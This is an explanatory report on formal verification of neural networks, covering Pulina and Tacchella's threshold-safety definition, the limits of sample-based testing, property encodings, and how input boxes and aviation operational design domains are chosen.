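# Neural network safety as output within fixed thresholds over a box of inputs

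## What a network computes, and why tests on examples fall short

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function fits a set of examples. Engineers use these functions where nobody can write down the right formula by hand. Some of the uses are dangerous, such as advising an aircraft on how to avoid another one or predicting where the hand of an industrial robot will end up. Calling such a network safe requires a definition precise enough to check. In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, computer scientists at the University of Genoa, proposed one of the earliest in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They define a network as safe if its output stays between a lower and an upper threshold for every input within stated limits. To see why they required this for every input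 instead of relying on many tests, one has to know what a network computes.

### Weighted sums and activation functions

Pulina and Tacchella studied feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers of units called neurons and never loop back. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a simple function, the activation function, to the sum. The two activation functions that matter here are the logistic function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ReLU, max(0, r), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

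With a single layer of m logistic neurons between n inputs and one output, the whole network is

ν(x) = c₁σ(y₁) + … + cₘσ(yₘ) + d, where yⱼ = aⱼ₁x₁ + … + aⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ.

The a's and c's are weights, and the b's and d are biases. Deeper networks repeat the step, using the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a ReLU network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and three neurons, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂). The output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂). Inputs 3 and 5 give 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, and inputs 4 and −1 give 5 + 0 − 1 = 4. The network always outputs the larger of its two inputs, because max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) equals x₂, and max(0, x₁ − x₂) adds the difference whenever x₁ is larger.

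Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights to less tidy values, such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. The new network outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79 for the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), but 0.07 for (−5, −5), where the maximum is −5. A tester with only the first three results would probably conclude that the network computes the maximum with a small error. In fact, its output cannot fall below 0.07 for any pair of inputs, because a ReLU neuron never passes on a negative number, the weights on the network's output are all positive (0.24, 0.84 and 0.97), and the output bias is 0.07. This short argument from the weights holds for all pairs of numbers, including those that nobody has tested.

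### Training, and the function it leaves behind

Training a neural network can give unpredictable results. It starts from a set of examples, each an input paired with the output it should produce. In back-propagation, the standard method, the computer runs the examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts every weight and bias slightly to reduce it, and repeats this until the error stops falling. A different set of examples yields different weights. Pulina and Tacchella point out that no choice of examples can guarantee a good result, because the network may underfit (miss the pattern) or overfit (match the examples closely and go wrong elsewhere). *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) likewise states that the learning process offers no formal guarantee that the resulting behaviour is correct. Verification therefore starts from the trained network,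 regardless of how it was trained.

Once training stops, the weights are constant, so the network is a fixed function that gives the same output for the same input. As Bollig notes, it follows a precise sequence of instructions, like a program, although nobody wrote it as one. The question of whether its output can ever leave a given range therefore has a yes-or-no answer, even if that answer is hard to find.

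Developers more often ask how large the error is on average. In leave-one-out cross-validation, which Pulina and Tacchella used, the developer trains the network once for each example, holding that example back, and then measures the network's error on it. The usual summary is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. This is a sensible measure of general quality, but it can hide a single large error. If 999 predictions are exact and one is wrong by a metre, the root mean squared error is about 3 centimetres.

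The meaning of a network's output depends on the task. In regression, the output is a quantity, such as a price, a temperature or a position in metres. In classification, the network usually produces a score for each category, and the surrounding program picks the category with the best score. ACAS Xu, a standard test case in this field, is a set of 45 networks that use scores to help aircraft avoid collisions. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and produces five outputs, and the lowest output determines the turn the system advises. Adding 10 to all five outputs would not change the advice. Fixed limits on one score therefore mean little in a classifier of this kind, whereas fixed limits on a length or a dose have a clear practical meaning. Pulina and Tacchella wrote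 their definition for regression.

### Every input in a box

A closed interval [a, b] is the set of all real numbers from a to b, including both ends. When each input variable has its own closed interval, the possible combinations form a box, I = [a₁, b₁] × … × [aₙ, bₙ], which this report calls the input box. An input belongs to the box exactly when each of its variables lies in its own interval. The box is a rectangle for two variables and a brick for three. The same rule applies when there are too many variables to draw the box, as with the six joint angles of a robot arm.

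Even a small box holds infinitely many inputs. Testing every combination of 100 evenly spaced values for each of six variables takes 100⁶ runs, or a trillion, and still leaves the inputs between the grid points untested. Pulina and Tacchella call exhaustive testing "untenable".

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, distinguish a test, which checks one input vector, from formal verification, which is a proof that covers every input in a region. They write the claim to be proved as "for all x in the admissible set, the output has the required property". In practice, verification tools search for a counterexample, an x in the set whose output lacks the property. Finding one is enough to refute the claim. Passing tests, however many, does not prove it.

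### What clean samples establish

Passing tests on random inputs can still limit, with a stated confidence, how much of the box violates the limits. Suppose the network's output violates them on a fraction p of the box's volume, and a tester draws N inputs from the box uniformly and independently at random. Each draw misses the violating region with probability 1 − p, so all N miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N for large N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of the N samples violates the limits, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most about 3/N of the box does. If the violating share were any larger, the chance of finding no violations would be less than 5%.

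Medicine has used the formula for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons with more than 30 patients for complications they had not yet seen. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists exactly how many trials without a failure are needed to bound the failure rate: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for below 1% and 2,995 for below 0.1%.

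3,000 clean samples are consistent with violations in up to 0.1% of the box. Lowering that bound to one part in a million takes about three million samples, and no finite number lowers it to zero. Better statistics cannot remove this limit. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves, for systems in which a model's predictions feed an optimiser, that detecting a violation rate of ν takes on the order of 1/ν samples. A system with no violations always produces a clean run, but a system with violation rate ν also produces one with probability (1 − ν)^M over M samples. The tester sees the same data in both cases, so any decision rule must give the same verdict.

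Random sampling works well when the violating region is large. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimated that one ACAS Xu network violates a required property on at least 2.35% of its inputs. Two hundred random samples would all miss a region that size less than 1% of the time. They would also roughly show how large the region is, which an ordinary verification tool does not, because it stops at one counterexample.

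Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a more general case for clean results from tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. If the harm would occur in 1% of trials, 520 prompts without a harmful answer provide 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. But Kaur is comparing two candidate failure rates, both above zero. One failure refutes a claim about every input in a box, however many other tests pass.

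The bound of 3/N also applies only to the volume of violating inputs, which is a poor guide to how often violations will occur in use. Most inputs in operation may come from a tiny part of the box, so a violating 0.1% could cause frequent failures or none, depending on how often its inputs arise. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) addresses this by modelling how likely each class of situation is in operation and re-weighting the test results to match. The result is still a failure rate, and it is only as accurate as the model of operation.

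Nor does the bound limit how far the output strays. Take a network with one input on the interval [0, 1] and the function

ν(x) = k · [max(0, x − a) − 2·max(0, x − a − 0.0005) + max(0, x − a − 0.001)],

which needs only three ReLU neurons. It is zero everywhere except on a stretch of width 0.001 starting at a, where it climbs to a peak of 0.0005k and comes back down. Raising k raises the peak and leaves the stretch as narrow as before. Three thousand random samples miss the stretch altogether about one time in twenty, and they do so whether the peak is 2 or 2 million.

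Deliberate search finds violations that random sampling misses, but it can miss some too. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the usual search methods did not find.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) bounds the violating share without sampling. The method divides the box into smaller boxes, proves that some contain no violations and that others contain only violations, and adds up their probabilities. The resulting lower and upper limits hold with certainty, whereas sampling offers 95% confidence. An upper limit above zero still does not rule out violations, and ruling them out requires a proof over the whole box.

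### "Safety" in the narrow sense

In computer science, a safety property states that some specified bad thing never happens. For example, two programs never write to the same file at the same moment, or a controller never takes longer than ten milliseconds to respond. A liveness property states instead that some good thing eventually happens, such as a program finishing its work. The bad thing in a safety property must be definite enough that one could point to the moment it occurred. For a network under Pulina and Tacchella's definition, that moment is when a single input produces an output outside the thresholds.

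This sense of "safe" is much narrower than the ordinary one. Traffic lights that stay red in every direction forever satisfy the property "never green both ways", but they make the junction useless. A safety property rules out only the bad outcome specified in it, so much depends on whether someone has specified the right one.

Pulina and Tacchella wrote that industry, with some exceptions, confined neural networks to systems that meet only the lowest safety integrity levels, which rank how dependable a safety function has to be. The main reason they gave was the lack of effective methods for assuring that a network's outputs would not create hazards. They meant their definition for cases where an out-of-range output is unacceptable in itself, and their examples were the upper and lower limits on a robot arm's reach, the percentage of a component in a mixture, and the dose of a drug for a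 patient. People can state these limits before training, even though nobody can write down the right output for each input. A pharmacist who knows that a drug's maximum dose is 10 milligrams can reject an output of 12 without knowing the right dose for the patient.

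## The definition, piece by piece

Pulina and Tacchella take a network ν with n inputs and one output and treat it as a function ν: I → O. Here I is the input box D₁ × … × Dₙ, with Dᵢ = [aᵢ, bᵢ], and the output domain O = [a, b] is a closed interval too. The network is safe if

for all x ∈ I, ν(x) ∈ [l, h],

where l and h are constants in O. The sign ∈ means "belongs to". Whichever input x one picks from the box, the output ν(x) must be at least l and at most h. This property is threshold safety, and l and h are the safety thresholds.

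The intervals include their endpoints, so an output of exactly h is safe. Each input interval has aᵢ ≤ bᵢ, so the box is never empty. Over an empty box, every network would count as safe, because any claim about all members of an empty set is true. If aᵢ = bᵢ, that input is fixed at a single value.

Because l and h are constants, the same limits apply to every input in the box. A single condition therefore cannot set a maximum dose that depends on the patient's weight. A user can approximate such a limit with several conditions, each with its own box and thresholds, such as one for patients weighing 40 to 50 kilograms and another for those weighing 50 to 60.

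### The output domain and the thresholds

O and [l, h] are both intervals of outputs. O is guaranteed to contain every output the network produces on the box, while [l, h] is the range the user requires, and the network's outputs may fall outside it. If O were defined as [l, h], every network would count as safe.

For the networks in the 2010 paper, the output weights cⱼ and bias d are enough to find a valid O. A logistic neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so its contribution cⱼσ(yⱼ) lies between 0 and cⱼ. The network's output therefore lies between d plus the sum of the negative c's and d plus the sum of the positive ones. With output weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, O can be [−0.9, 2.6]. This holds for any input, not just those in the box. Such a network might or might not keep its output between 0 and 1, so those thresholds would be a real requirement.

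Pulina and Tacchella use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints, and O is the range it searches for the output. If O is too narrow, the solver cannot find violations outside it. If O is correct, setting h = b imposes only a lower limit, because the upper limit then holds automatically.

### From infinitely many inputs to two numbers

The condition covers infinitely many inputs, but whether it holds depends only on the network's smallest output m and largest output M over the box. Logistic and ReLU neurons are continuous, meaning that their output never jumps as the input moves gradually. Adding continuous functions with weights, or applying one to the result of another, gives a continuous function, so the whole network is continuous. A continuous function always reaches a smallest and a largest value on a closed and bounded set, and the box is such a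 set, so the network reaches both m and M.

The output also takes every value between m and M. The straight line from an input that gives m to one that gives M stays inside the box, and the output changes along it without jumping, so it passes through every value in between. The outputs over the box therefore fill exactly the interval [m, M], which is the true output range.

Threshold safety then amounts to two inequalities, l ≤ m and M ≤ h. Every output lies between m and M, so if both inequalities hold, every output also lies between l and h. If m is below l, the input that gives m is a counterexample, and if M is above h, the input that gives M is one.

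Because the network is continuous, if its output exceeds h at some input, it also exceeds h at all inputs close enough to it. So as long as every interval of the box has some width, violations fill a region with positive volume, although it may be far too small for random sampling to hit. A network built from step functions can instead have a violation at a single isolated point. For example, let H(r) be 1 when r is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Then H(x) + H(−x) − 1 is 1 at x = 0 and 0 everywhere else, so with an upper threshold of 0.5 it has exactly one counterexample.

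### What follows from the definition

The inequalities l ≤ m and M ≤ h can be checked separately, and a user may care about only one of them. For example, an overdose is usually a more urgent worry than a slightly low dose. A tool that checks lower limits can also check upper ones, because ν(x) ≤ h holds exactly when −ν(x) ≥ −h, and reversing the signs of the output weights and bias turns ν into −ν.

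*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a one-sided property as its running example. The task is to prove that the output of a network computing −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) always exceeds −5 on the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. At most one of the two neurons is active at a time, so the output equals −|x₁ + x₂|. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, the true output range is [−4, 0], and the property holds by a margin of 1.

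Threshold safety must hold for every input in I, so the network is unsafe if any x in I gives ν(x) < l or ν(x) > h. Pulina and Tacchella express this violation as constraints and have their solver search for values that satisfy them. If the solver proves that there are none, the network is safe.

A safe network stays safe when the box shrinks or the thresholds widen. Removing inputs can raise the smallest output m or lower the largest output M, but never the reverse, and wider thresholds only admit more outputs. It follows that an unsafe network stays unsafe when the box grows or the thresholds tighten, so a few checks can settle many cases. Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm network failed with thresholds of ±0.55 metres and passed with ±0.575, so its largest output in either direction lies between those two distances. It must also fail with any symmetric thresholds narrower than ±0.55 metres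 and pass with any wider than ±0.575.

A checker may also split the box into pieces. If the pieces cover the whole box, the network is safe on the box exactly when it is safe on every piece. Safety on two separate boxes does not guarantee safety in the gap between them.

### A two-input network worked in full

Consider the network

ν(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Each neuron either passes its sum on or outputs 0, which gives four cases. Neighbouring cases agree where they meet.

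| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Output | Values on the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 2x₁ | 0 to 2 |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| at most 0 | at most 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true output range is [0, 2]. The output reaches 0 at (−1, 0), where both sums are −1, and 2 at (1, 0), where both sums are 1.

With thresholds [0, 3] the network is safe, because its outputs lie between 0 and 2. With [0, 1.5] it is unsafe. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample, as is every other input with x₁ = 1, since they all give 2. The violating inputs fill about 14% of the square. Raising the upper threshold to 1.9999 shrinks this to about one part in 40,000, and those inputs exceed the threshold by at most 0.0001, but the network is still unsafe because the definition allows no violations.

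Shrinking the box can restore safety. If x₁ stays between −1 and 0.5, with x₂ as before, the largest output is 1.5, at (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The network is then safe for [0, 1.5], because an output equal to the threshold counts as safe.

In this example, the corners of the square give the minimum and maximum outputs, 0 at (−1, −1) and 2 at (1, 1). Checking only the corners does not work in general. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs 0 at both ends of [−1, 1] but 1 at x = 0.

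For larger networks, finding m and M exactly can be very hard, but a proof of safety may not need them. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, use the fact that a network is safe if some set contains all of its outputs and no unsafe value. An output bound contains all of the outputs, so it proves safety if it contains no unsafe value. For the worked network, interval propagation gives the bound [0, 4]. This proves the network safe for the thresholds [0, 5] but leaves [0, 3] undecided, although the network is safe for both.

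### Several outputs, and conditions in pairs

When a network has several outputs y₁, …, yₖ, the simplest extension gives each its own pair of thresholds, so the outputs must also stay in a box. This works for a network that predicts the three coordinates of a robot's hand, but not for requirements that relate one output to another. Suppose a network with one input x between 0 and 10 has the outputs y₁ = x + 1 and y₂ = x. The first always exceeds the second by 1, but their ranges, [1, 11] and [0, 10], overlap almost completely. Separate thresholds that allow these ranges would also allow y₁ = 2 with y₂ = 9.

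Xiang and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the safe outputs form any set S. The network is safe if none of its outputs, for inputs in the given set, falls outside S. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey whose authors include Pulina and Tacchella, write the same idea as a pair of conditions:

for all x and y, if pre(x) holds and y = ν(x), then post(y) holds.

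The precondition, pre, describes the inputs the property covers, and the postcondition, post, describes acceptable outputs. In the 2010 definition, pre(x) is "x is in the box" and post(y) is "l ≤ y ≤ h". Leofante and colleagues call a property of this form invariance and regard the 2010 paper as the first to check it automatically. Bunel and colleagues trace network verification back further, to Zakrzewski's mathematical analysis of 2001.

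Current tools use this pairing, usually with the output condition reversed. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) define a query as a network, an input domain and an output domain, which typically describes unsafe behaviour. The query is satisfiable if some input in the input domain has an output in the output domain. When the output domain describes unsafe behaviour, "unsatisfiable" therefore means that the network is safe on the input domain, which can confuse newcomers. For threshold safety, the input domain is the box, and the output domain is all numbers below l or above h.

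Bollig studies a common restricted form of query, in which each domain is defined by linear inequalities that must all hold. The outputs below l and those above h form two separate pieces, so threshold safety takes two such queries, one for each threshold. On the input side, inequalities such as x₁ ≤ x₂ can restrict the box to a region with a slanted boundary. However, the input set may again be empty. If someone mistakenly requires both x₁ ≥ 5 and x₁ ≤ 3, no input qualifies, so the query is unsatisfiable and every network passes.

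### Turning several outputs into one

A few extra layers can turn a condition on many outputs into a limit on a single number. For a single linear requirement, c₁y₁ + … + cₖyₖ > b, Bunel and colleagues add a neuron with weights c₁, …, cₖ and bias −b, whose output is positive exactly when the requirement holds. They take the minimum of these neurons' outputs if several requirements must all hold, and the maximum if any one is enough. Nesting these steps covers every combination of linear inequalities with "and" and "or". The resulting network has a single output, and the property holds if the smallest value of that output over the input set is positive.

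The most common use is to show that a classifier gives one category the highest score. With three scores y₀, y₁ and y₂, category 0 wins when y₀ − y₁ and y₀ − y₂ are both positive. One extra layer computes the differences u = y₀ − y₁ and v = y₀ − y₂, and the minimum of u and v is

min(u, v) = u − ReLU(u − v).

If u is larger than v, the ReLU neuron outputs u − v, and subtracting that from u leaves v. Otherwise the neuron outputs 0, which leaves u. Scores of 4, 1 and 3.5 give u = 3 and v = 0.5, so the new output is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and category 0 wins by that amount. If the last score rises to 4.2, v and the new output both become −0.2, so the input is a counterexample. Adding 10 to all three scores changes neither the winner nor the new output. For the ACAS Xu networks, where the lowest score wins, the differences are reversed to y₁ − y₀ and so on.

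The same construction merges the two thresholds into one question. Define

g(x) = min(ν(x) − l, h − ν(x)).

The difference ν(x) − l is how far the output is above the lower threshold, h − ν(x) is how far it is below the upper one, and g(x) is the smaller of the two. The network is safe exactly when g(x) ≥ 0 throughout the box. With thresholds [−1, 3], the smallest value of g for the worked network is 1, so the network is safe by a margin of 1. With [0, 1.5], g(1, 0) = min(2, −0.5) = −0.5, so the output at (1, 0) exceeds the upper threshold by 0.5.

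The extra layers can also measure the violation directly. For example, to search for inputs with y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃, *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) adds the neurons ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), whose sum is positive exactly when at least one of the inequalities holds. For thresholds l and h, the corresponding sum is ReLU(l − ν(x)) + ReLU(ν(x) − h), which is 0 when the output is within the thresholds and otherwise equals its distance from the nearer threshold.

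Sign conventions vary. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) aim to prove that the single output is at least 0, while Bunel and colleagues require it to be strictly positive. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) combines its inequalities with a maximum and requires the result to be at most 0. Shmuel and Katz treat a positive output as the violation. The difference between "at least 0" and "above 0" matters only when the network's output exactly reaches a threshold, as the worked network's does with [0, 3]. The smallest g is then 0, so the network is safe under the 2010 definition but fails a strict test. If l is lowered to −0.001, the network passes both tests.

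Bunel and colleagues point out that the rewriting doesn't make the problem easier to solve, since the new network still contains the original one. But it lets one procedure handle every property of this kind, including those with several "or" clauses that earlier work had split into separate queries.

### Comparing two inputs or two networks

Some requirements compare outputs from separate runs or separate networks. Bollig's examples include a loan decision that must not depend on a sensitive feature such as gender, and a small network that must give the same answers as the larger one it will replace. For networks that output a quantity, both requirements can be expressed as threshold safety by subtracting one output from the other and requiring the difference to stay within fixed thresholds.

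When a small network ν′ replaces a large network ν, the difference ν(x) − ν′(x) is itself the output of a network, one that runs both on the same input and subtracts. Thresholds of −ε and ε on that difference require the two outputs to differ by at most ε everywhere in the box. Leofante and colleagues suggest such a tolerance where exact equality would be too strict.

In the loan example, z stands for the ordinary features, and s and s′ stand for two values of the sensitive one. Two copies of the same network, combined into one, compute ν(z, s) − ν(z, s′). The inputs z, s and s′ each have their own intervals, so they still form a box. With thresholds of −ε and ε, safety means that changing the sensitive feature alone never moves the score by more than ε. The combined network has about twice as many neurons to check.

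Subtraction does not help with requirements that mix "for all" and "there is". One of Bollig's exercises asks for a formula stating that for every possible pair of outputs, there is some input from which the network produces it. A counterexample would be a pair that no input produces. Confirming one would take a proof about every input, because running the network once checks only one input.

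## Choosing the input box

A proof of threshold safety covers every input in the box and none outside it. If the box is too small, the network will receive inputs that the proof does not cover. If it is too large, the network may fail the check only because of inputs that never occur. Since shrinking the box never makes a safe network unsafe, a developer whose network fails the check has an incentive to shrink the box until the network passes. The developer therefore needs reasons for the box's limits that do not depend on how the network behaves.

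### Physical limits, operating conditions and data

The widest limits in common use are physical. A joint of a robot arm has mechanical stops, and a temperature sensor has a lowest and a highest reading. An input that comes straight from the sensor cannot fall outside these limits, even when the sensor is broken and sticks at its maximum. But the box may be far larger than the range in normal use. A pressure sensor may read up to 400 bar on a machine that runs at about 10 bar. If all the training examples come from around 10 bar, training does little to control the output at 300 bar. The network may then exceed its output thresholds somewhere in the full box and still work well in the machine.

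Operating conditions usually give narrower limits. The designer states the conditions in which the system should work, for example air temperatures from −20 to 40 °C, and derives the box from them. The weather can still reach 43 °C, which is outside that box. Someone also has to translate the conditions into the numbers that the network receives, which is easy for a temperature but hard for "light rain" when the input is a camera image.

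Developers can also take the limits from the training data, using the smallest and largest value of each variable. This gives the smallest box that contains all the examples and requires no knowledge of the application. However, one bad record can make the box far too large. If 999 temperatures lie between 10 and 35 °C and a faulty record shows 850, the interval becomes [10, 850], and 97% of it contains no data except the faulty record. Cutting off the most extreme 1% of each variable's values removes most such errors, but with 20 independent variables it also leaves about 18% of the records outside the box. An extreme value may also be correct, in which case cutting it off excludes an especially informative record.

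A box fitted to the data can also be too small. Suppose a developer has N independent readings of one variable, all taken under the same conditions. The next reading is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 readings, so it is a new minimum or maximum with probability 2/(N + 1). With 1,000 readings this is about 0.2%, and with 20 variables up to 4% of new inputs lie outside the box. These figures assume that conditions stay the same. If the developer collected the data in summer, most winter inputs may lie outside.

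### The operational design domain in aviation

Aviation regulators call the conditions under which an AI component should work its operational design domain (ODD). Makers of self-driving cars develop these domains from scenarios, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes describing an aircraft component's domain by parameters instead, which is closer to an input box.

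The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same approach in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It asks a company seeking approval to define the parameters of the component's ODD, each with a range, and to trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system. The component's range may be narrower than the system's, which limits the design to conditions where the network performs well enough. In exceptional cases it may be wider, if training on extra conditions improves performance. EASA also allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, so an ODD need not be a box. Some parameters, such as camera blur caused by vibration, are not network inputs.

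EASA expects experts to review whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete. It also asks for requirements on monitoring the ODD in operation and on detecting inputs unlike the training data. It lists three options for outliers in the data: keeping them, capping them at a limit or removing them.

The concept paper gives less detail on how to set the ranges. EASA expected industry standards to supply the definitions, and in 2024 a joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE was still working on such a standard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise finds only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its networks.

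The concept paper is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal would apply the general framework to the rules of each aviation domain, and was planned for 2026 according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

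EASA also wants test data that cover the whole ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, point out that the guidance does not specify how to demonstrate this. They propose dividing each parameter's range into bins and requiring at least one test in every combination of bins. They tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the three remaining variables: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the aircraft's own vertical speed (32) and the time until the two aircraft are closest (60). Nearly two million rows of existing simulation data, which had not been designed for coverage, filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%.

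A filled bin shows only that a test took place there. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the network behaves correctly across the bin.

### What a box leaves out

A box limits each input separately and does not capture how the inputs relate. Suppose two thermometers measure the same room, with readings scaled to [0, 1], and never differ by more than 0.1. The smallest box containing all possible pairs of readings is the unit square, but the pairs all lie in a band along its diagonal. This band covers only 19% of the square, because the two triangles outside it have legs of 0.9 and a combined area of 0.9² = 0.81.

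The share of the box in which n thermometers all agree to within 0.1 is n·0.1ⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)·0.1ⁿ. This share falls quickly as inputs are added, from 2.8% for three thermometers to 0.0055% for six.

This can make a useful network fail the safety check. The network ν(x₁, x₂) = 10·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 10 at (1, 0), so it is unsafe on the square with thresholds [0, 2]. In the band, its output never exceeds 1. The input (1, 0) is a genuine counterexample because the network itself outputs 10 there, but two working thermometers would never produce that input.

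If one thermometer breaks and sticks at 0 while the room is hot, the network receives the pair (1, 0). Whether to exclude the other 81% of the square therefore depends on whether another part of the system detects the fault before the readings reach the network.

Stefani and colleagues use relations of this kind to reduce the number of bins. In their case study, a conflict requires the two aircraft to be less than 100 feet apart in altitude when they are closest. The other aircraft flies level, and the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With t seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if their altitudes differ by at most about 100 + 53t feet. This limit is about 630 feet at 10 seconds and reaches the full range of 1,500 feet at about 26 seconds. A second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already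 moving apart vertically. Together the rules cut the 192,000 combinations to 76,416.

The first rule follows from the geometry, but the second discards too much. An aircraft might be 50 feet below the other and descending at 100 feet per minute, 20 seconds before the two are closest. It is moving away, but it will add only 33 feet of separation by then, for a total of 83 feet. That is a conflict by the study's own 100-foot limit. The second rule discards this combination, although Stefani and colleagues write that their method discards no safety-relevant ones.

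The excluded situations can still occur. The rules excluded as harmless 4,454 of the 6,455 combinations that appeared in the simulation data. A proof that leaves them out does not cover the advice a pilot would get in those situations.

### Constraints, unions of boxes and probabilities

The most direct remedy is to add linear inequalities to the box. For the thermometers, these are x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.1. The VerticalCAS altitude rule also consists of linear inequalities, since it limits the altitude difference to a constant plus a multiple of the time. With these inequalities added, the simplest checking methods no longer suffice. Interval propagation starts from one interval per input, so it cannot use a condition that links two inputs.

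A change of variables sometimes avoids this. The developer can write the thermometer readings as x₁ = u and x₂ = u + d, with u in [0, 1] and d in [−0.1, 0.1]. The new variables form a box, and the old ones are linear functions of them, so the developer can merge the change of variables into the network's first layer. In the example, x₁ − x₂ becomes −d, and interval propagation immediately gives the correct output range, [0, 1]. The new box covers slightly more than the band, because x₂ can run from −0.1 to 1.1.

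Some input sets need several boxes. The second VerticalCAS rule leaves two: one in which the other aircraft is above and the pilot's own is climbing or level, and one in which the other aircraft is below and the pilot's own is descending or level. No set of linear inequalities that must all hold describes the two boxes together, but a developer can check them one at a time.

Boxes can also approximate a slanted region. Ten upright strips, each just tall enough to contain its part of the thermometer band, cover 28% of the square. A hundred strips cover 19.9%, close to the band's actual 19%. But each strip needs a separate check, and the number of boxes grows rapidly with the number of related inputs.

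Another option is to use the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex set that contains every example. It follows slanted boundaries better than a box does. In their review of earlier work, Stefani and colleagues note that the hull includes gaps in the data and requires a lot of computation when there are many variables.

A more radical change replaces "for every input" with a probability. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, assume that the input X follows a known distribution. They then require the output to be safe with probability at least 1 − ε. For a single upper threshold, the condition is

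P(ν(X) ≤ h) ≥ 1 − ε.

To check the condition, the method draws random inputs, runs the network on each and fits a set around the outputs. With enough samples, the set contains a new output with probability at least 1 − ε, at a chosen level of confidence. If the set lies on the safe side of the threshold, the condition holds. The method works for any network and any distribution, including one in which the two thermometers always agree. Applying it separately to the lower and upper thresholds limits the total probability of a violation to 2ε.

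Using a statistical model of the inputs gives a weaker claim, which also depends on the assumed distribution. People seldom know the distribution well at its extremes, where accidents tend to happen. Regulators may not accept this approach either. Stefani and colleagues point out that if a rule requires every combination of conditions to be covered, a statistical model doesn't reduce the number of combinations. The certification authority would have to agree to drop combinations because they are improbable.

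### One large box or many small ones

A single box over the whole operating range works best when there are few inputs and each has a physical meaning. Every combination of joint angles within a robot arm's limits corresponds to a real hand position, so a limit on the predicted position makes sense throughout the box. The published test case for the ACAS Xu aircraft-avoidance networks also uses wide ranges of physical quantities.

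For images, however, a box that allows every pixel to take any value contains almost nothing but noise, which has no correct category. Researchers therefore usually draw a tiny box around a single image x, in which each pixel may change by at most ε, giving the intervals [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε]. The network passes if it assigns every image in this box to the same category as x. This property, called robustness, protects against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them.

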